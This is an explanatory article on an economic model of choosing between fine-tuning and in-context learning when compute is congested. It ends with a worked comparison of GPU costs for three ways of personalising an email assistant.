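A method that suits one user may be too expensive when everyone wants it. Zhang, Yang and Bergemann (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning*, built an economic model of this choice. Each user picks a method and a number of examples, n, and tries to minimize

error(n) + R_method · n · (p + h(R))

R_method is the amount of computing that one example requires, and it is larger for fine-tuning. The platform charges p per unit of computing, and the cost of waiting, h(R), grows with total demand R.

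The error comes from a simplified linear model in which a user's task has d dimensions and pretraining covered only r of them. For one version of the model, the errors are

In-context learning: 2σ²r / (n + 2σ²/ζ) + (d − r)τ

Fine-tuning: 2σ²d / n

Here σ² is the noise in the user's examples, τ is how much tasks vary along each dimension, and ζ measures the error before personalization on the dimensions that pretraining covered. The model can't learn the uncovered dimensions from examples in the prompt, so the term (d − r)τ doesn't shrink however many examples the prompt contains. The model can learn those dimensions through fine-tuning, but fine-tuning works very badly with few examples.

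When d = 10, r = 8, σ² = 4, τ = 1 and ζ = 2, in-context learning has an error of 7.3 with eight examples, compared with 10 for fine-tuning. With 40 examples, the error falls to 3.5 for in-context learning and 2 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has the lower error from about 15 examples onward.

Congestion can change which method has the lower total cost. Suppose each example takes one unit of computing in the prompt and six in fine-tuning, and each user picks the best number of examples, n, for each method. When a unit costs 0.002, including the cost of waiting, the lowest total cost is 2.0 with fine-tuning and 2.7 with in-context learning. If congestion raises the unit cost to 0.01, the totals become 4.4 and 3.6, so in-context learning is now better even though the user's data and task haven't changed.

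In equilibrium, users fine-tune when the system is quiet and switch to prompts when it is busy. More precise pretraining always reduces congestion, but pretraining that covers more of the task can increase it. Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding fine-tuning to in-context learning never lowers a platform's maximum profit, provided that fine-tuning uses enough additional resources. They checked the error formulas by training a small GPT-2 model on linear regression. As predicted, in-context learning stopped improving at a level set by the task dimensions that pretraining did not cover, while fine-tuning did worse than in-context learning with very few examples and better with 500.

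Two assumptions limit how well this applies to chat assistants. The model includes the cost of each example only once, whereas a prompt adds cost at every request and an adapter adds it mainly during training. The profit result also assumes that the platform sells computing by the unit, so heavier use brings in more money. If users pay a flat monthly fee, heavier use raises the platform's costs but not its revenue.

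Zhang and colleagues also reviewed 21 AI companies. Two of them (9.5%) offered both methods in 2021, and 15 (71.4%) did in 2025. This increase is consistent with their result, though competition and cheaper training could also explain it. The count covers services that let customers fine-tune a model, typically for a business task, so it doesn't show that any company trains an adapter for each consumer.

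The memory features of the main assistants work through the model's input. The PRISK study lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among commercial systems with persistent memory. According to the study, Google's April 2026 documentation for Gemini Enterprise covers user profiles, saved memories, connected data sources and administrator controls, and Anthropic's announcement of Claude 4 covers memory kept in files.

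### A worked choice for one service

Suppose a company runs an email assistant for a million small businesses, including Marta's bakery. It uses Mistral 7B, and each user makes ten requests a day in two sittings and gets answers of about 300 tokens. The company is considering three designs:

- **Fixed pairs:** the same eight pairs in every prompt.
- **Summary and retrieval:** a 300-token summary and two retrieved pairs.
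- **Adapter:** a rank-8 adapter for each user, retrained monthly in 20 seconds.

We assume that one GPU reads 10,000 prompt tokens a second and that personal adapters slow generation as much as 128 adapters did in Li and colleagues' test.

| | Fixed pairs | Summary and retrieval | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens read per day, no caching | 52 billion | 16 billion | 0 |
| Extra tokens read per day, with caching | 10.4 billion | 13.6 billion | 0 |
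| GPUs for that reading, with caching | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| GPUs for monthly training | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| GPUs for slower generation | not counted | not counted | 6 |

The totals of 12, 16 and 14 GPUs are too close to favor one option, given such rough assumptions. The fixed pairs would need 60 GPUs without caching. Once cached, they take less compute to read than the shorter prompt, whose retrieved pairs change with every question and so can't be reused from a cache.

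The fixed pairs need more memory. For a batch of 256 users, their keys and values take about 175 GB, compared with 54 GB for the summary and retrieved pairs. Two 80 GB GPUs cannot hold 175 GB, so the company would have to run the fixed pairs in smaller batches, which raises the cost of generation.

The summary and retrieval design is the best place to start. It works for new users, adapts to changes in taste without retraining, makes deletion manageable and still works after a change of base model. The company should keep demographic facts out of the summary unless an email needs them.

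Adapters may still be worthwhile for people who have written hundreds of emails. For the 20,000 most active users, they would take up 168 GB and use about 110 GPU-hours a month. The company could show these users unlabeled drafts from the prompt design, their own adapter and another user's adapter. It could then keep the adapters only if users prefer the drafts from their own adapter to both of the others.
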